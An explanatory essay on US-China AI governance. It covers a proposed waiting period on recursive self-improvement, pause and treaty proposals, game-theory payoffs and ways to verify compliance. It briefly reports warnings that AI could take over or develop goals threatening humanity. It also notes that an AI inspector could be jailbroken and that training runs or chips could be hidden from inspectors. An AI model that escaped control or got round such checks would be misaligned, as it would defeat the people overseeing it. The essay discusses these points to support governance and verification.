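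Narrow cooperation doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous model. An alert comes after something has gone wrong, and a developer can still release a model that fails a better test. Sharing tests can also backfire. Hacking tasks with automatic grading are what a developer needs for reinforcement learning, so a government that shares its best test may help the other side train a model that is better at hacking.

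Governments can reduce that risk by exchanging a test's design and pass mark while keeping its tasks private. As for the larger objection, any later limit on what models may do would need an agreed way to tell when a model had reached it, which officials could not negotiate without first comparing their methods.

### Limiting development itself

Amodei has proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer that finishes a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Amodei offered this as a principle for US law, so covering China would take a separate agreement. Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait for itself. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026)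 presents the difference as a sign of the pressure from investors and rivals.

A fixed wait before each build adds proportionally more delay as research gets faster. Suppose four successive models take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days to build because each speeds up the work on the next. Without waits, the series takes 225 days. If all work stopped during the waits, a 14-day wait before each build would extend the series to 281 days, and a 75-day wait would extend it to 525. The last model would take 29 or 90 days instead of 15. The real delay would be shorter because staff could keep working with the older model.

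Using the forecasting model he had applied to the pretraining delay, Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. To have these effects, the longer wait would have to begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal.

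Other people want development to stop. Lifland, who favours an immediate pause, would resume development only if talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race regardless. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, and thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

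A US law would not stop DeepSeek from training a model in China. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, therefore drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the US and China. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations. Training Qwen4-Max probably took about 15 times as many, so the limit would prevent developers from training new models like those already on sale.

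Chinese officials have not proposed anything similar. *Qiushi*'s November essay came closest, warning that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that humans didn't expect and might threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, but notes that the essay doesn't call for a slowdown. In July, another commentary on *Qiushi*'s website had described stability without speed as stagnation, and speed without stability as recklessness.

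Some Chinese scholars have gone further. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University joined other Chinese and Western scientists in stating that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In January 2026 the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, published a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, so the subject is open to public discussion.

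Sceptics doubt that either side would keep to a limit. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that nobody has yet worked out what "pacing" AI would involve. As a partial answer, the Institute for Progress suggests setting danger thresholds in advance and moving people and chips to safety work or new applications only if AI research crosses one. A government that doubts the danger will ever arrive would give up little by agreeing to this.

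### What racing alone is worth

A simple game shows why reasonable people disagree. The US and China each choose to hold back or to race. The first number in each cell is the US payoff and the second is China's.

| If racing alone pays 4 | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the US gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the US gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. In a single round, both therefore race, even if they have goodwill toward each other. Each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

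| If racing alone pays 2 | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the best choice depends on what each side expects. Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. Then

holding back pays 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p,

racing pays 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p.

Holding back has the higher expected payoff when 3p > 1 + p, or p > 1/2, where p is the probability that the other side also holds back. At p = 0.6, holding back yields 1.8 and racing yields 1.6; at p = 0.4, the figures are 1.2 and 1.4. If the payoff for being left behind is −1 instead of the table's 0, the threshold rises to two-thirds.

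The first table reflects the belief that the first country to build very powerful AI will dominate the other. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises this zero-sum view, and Bauschard asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination. The second table reflects the belief that the winner will lose control of its own AI, in a disaster that would harm the winner too. Lifland's call for a pause fits the second table, and so does *Qiushi*'s warning about human survival, if party leaders believe it.

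In a single round, restraint can work only if both countries believe the second table describes their payoffs. If Washington thinks it would get 4 from racing alone, it will race, and Beijing will expect this and race too. Over repeated rounds, restraint could last even with the first table's payoffs, as long as no single victory settles the contest, each side would respond to cheating by racing from then on, and both care enough about later rounds.

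### How verification changes the choice

Inspections make compliance by the other side more likely and cheating less profitable. Suppose inspectors have a probability q of catching a cheater early enough for the other side to start racing too, so that both get 1. In the first table, cheating on a partner that holds back then pays 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. That is less than 3 once q is above one-third. The side that holds back while the other races now gets q instead of 0, because it sometimes finds out in time. Working through the comparison as before, holding back pays when

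p > (1 − q) / 2q in the first table, and p > (1 − q) / 2 in the second.

| Chance of catching a cheater in time | Confidence needed if racing alone pays 4 | Confidence needed if racing alone pays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Holding back never pays | 50% |
| 40% | 75% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 17% | 12.5% |

Even imperfect inspection can therefore make an agreement possible for a government that believes the first table describes its situation. False alarms make an agreement harder, because they restart the race when both countries were complying. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that the research organisation RAND wants the US to develop verification technology while the best strategy is still unclear.

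*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI. Three use security features in chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. But many of these technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested. The Institute for Progress estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification. The table covers the main methods.

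| Method | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Missing chips and unexpectedly large purchases | What the chips are doing, or chips that never entered the records |
| Data-centre inspection | Large training runs at known sites | Hidden sites and well-disguised work |
| Outside testing | Dangerous abilities in models that testers can use | Models the developer hides, or abilities the testers fail to bring out |
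| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and the purpose of the work | What insiders don't know or dare not report |

Chip counts have to be very accurate. If Chinese companies own about 1 million H100-equivalents and hide 5% of them, those 50,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 calculations in about two months at 40% of their maximum speed. They could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 in 14 hours, and 1,000 chips could reach it in a month. A stricter limit is therefore harder to verify, which explains why the treaty would track clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s.

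Inspectors could install meters in a data centre to record its electricity use. Training produces large, coordinated peaks in power use, while serving customers uses power more evenly. The Institute for Progress thinks these workloads may be easy to tell apart unless the operator disguises them. Reinforcement learning may be the easiest kind of training to disguise because it resembles serving customers.

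Inspectors could also repeat a random sample of the computations. If a forbidden project needs 1,000 separate jobs and inspectors check 0.5% of all jobs, they have a 99% chance (1 − 0.995^1000) of checking at least one of them. This works only on computers that the inspectors know about. Intelligence agencies would have to look for the others with satellite and infrared images, as they have done for nuclear treaties.

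Testing at release doesn't cover models that stay inside the company, so Amodei wants outside evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. But neither government would welcome the other's evaluators in its leading companies. One idea is to use a trusted AI system as the inspector. It would read confidential files, report only whether the developer had broken the agreement, and then wipe its memory. However, the developer could try to trick it with a jailbreak.

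Whistleblowers can reveal why a company is doing something, which a power meter can't. But a Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret project could face prosecution for leaking state secrets, so a treaty would have to protect such reports. Whistleblowing may also become less effective as AI takes over more of the research and fewer people know what a company is doing.

### What could still undermine an agreement

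Published weights are the most immediate obstacle to a speed limit. Anyone who can download a model can use it for AI research, so an open-weight developer could comply only by publishing later. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after launch, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would be five to seven and a half times as long. In a September 2026 essay, Zhou Li presents open weights and low prices as China's technical path and contrasts them with the closed models of leading US companies. A rule that seemed to ban that approach would meet resistance in Beijing.

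Who has to wait would also depend on which models the rule covered. If it covered only models more capable than any other in the world, K3.1 Pro would have been exempt, and US developers would do nearly all the waiting. If it covered each developer's best model, DeepSeek would have to wait even when a US company had been using a stronger one for months.

Smaller developers become a problem as training takes less compute. The Institute for Progress thinks pretraining efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in a year and 1,000 in two. Any fixed limit on compute would allow steadily more capable models. Lowering the limit each year would solve this, but inspectors would have to cover many more companies.

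Third countries host much of the computing. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House has claimed that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand through a cloud service. Inspectors would need the consent of such countries, which may not want to choose between rival sets of rules. Ten governments, including the US but not China, have formed a network of national AI institutes. *Qiushi* objects to small clubs that bypass the United Nations.

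Secret internal models weaken every rule that takes effect only when a model is released. The problem is not confined to companies, because a military laboratory could train a model that no company evaluator would ever see. DeepSeek and Zhipu are also not the only Chinese companies interested in AI-driven research. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

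Each country would also worry that an agreement might preserve the other's advantage. Suppose US models score 100, Chinese models score 90, and both gain three points a month. China then needs 3.3 months to reach today's US level. If a speed limit cuts both to one point a month, the gap stays at ten points, but China needs ten months to reach that level. A ceiling of 110 points would instead close the gap, because the US would reach it first and then wait while China caught up. The US should therefore prefer a speed limit, and China a ceiling.

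The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a discouraging precedent. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the US. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

### Ranking the possible commitments

The table starts with the commitments that demand least of both countries.

| Commitment | What each side reveals | What each side gives up |
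|---|---|---|
| Exchange of test methods | How it tests, but not its results | Almost nothing |
| Incident alerts | A failure and some of the model's abilities | The option of hiding an accident |
| Joint work against AI-assisted cyberattacks | What it knows about attackers, and perhaps how | Some freedom in its own hacking |
| Outside tests before release | What its next models can do | Time before launches, and some open-weight releases |
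| Waiting period before using a model for AI research | Unreleased models and how staff use them | Some of the speed gained from AI |
| Limit on training compute | Where its chips are and what they run | Larger models |
| Ban on superintelligence | Nearly all its chips and advanced research | The goal of its most ambitious developers |

Governments could start with commitments on test methods and alerts. These don't require inspectors, because a government would gain little by breaking them. Cooperation against cyberattacks is harder because each government suspects the other of using hackers. Commitments further down the table depend increasingly on verification.

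A waiting period would burden developers less than a limit on compute, but it is harder to check. Inspectors can estimate how many calculations a data centre performs, but to enforce a waiting period they would have to know whether staff were using a particular model to improve its successor or to fix an ordinary program. The Institute for Progress warns that some rules about purpose, such as allowing reinforcement learning only to make models safer, may be impossible to verify even in principle.

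Testing models before releasing their weights would burden Chinese developers more, while a waiting period would burden US developers more as long as they have the strongest internal models. Negotiators could trade one commitment for the other. DeepSeek has already promised to test its models without filters before publishing them, and Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait, so each government would be extending a practice that one of its companies has accepted.
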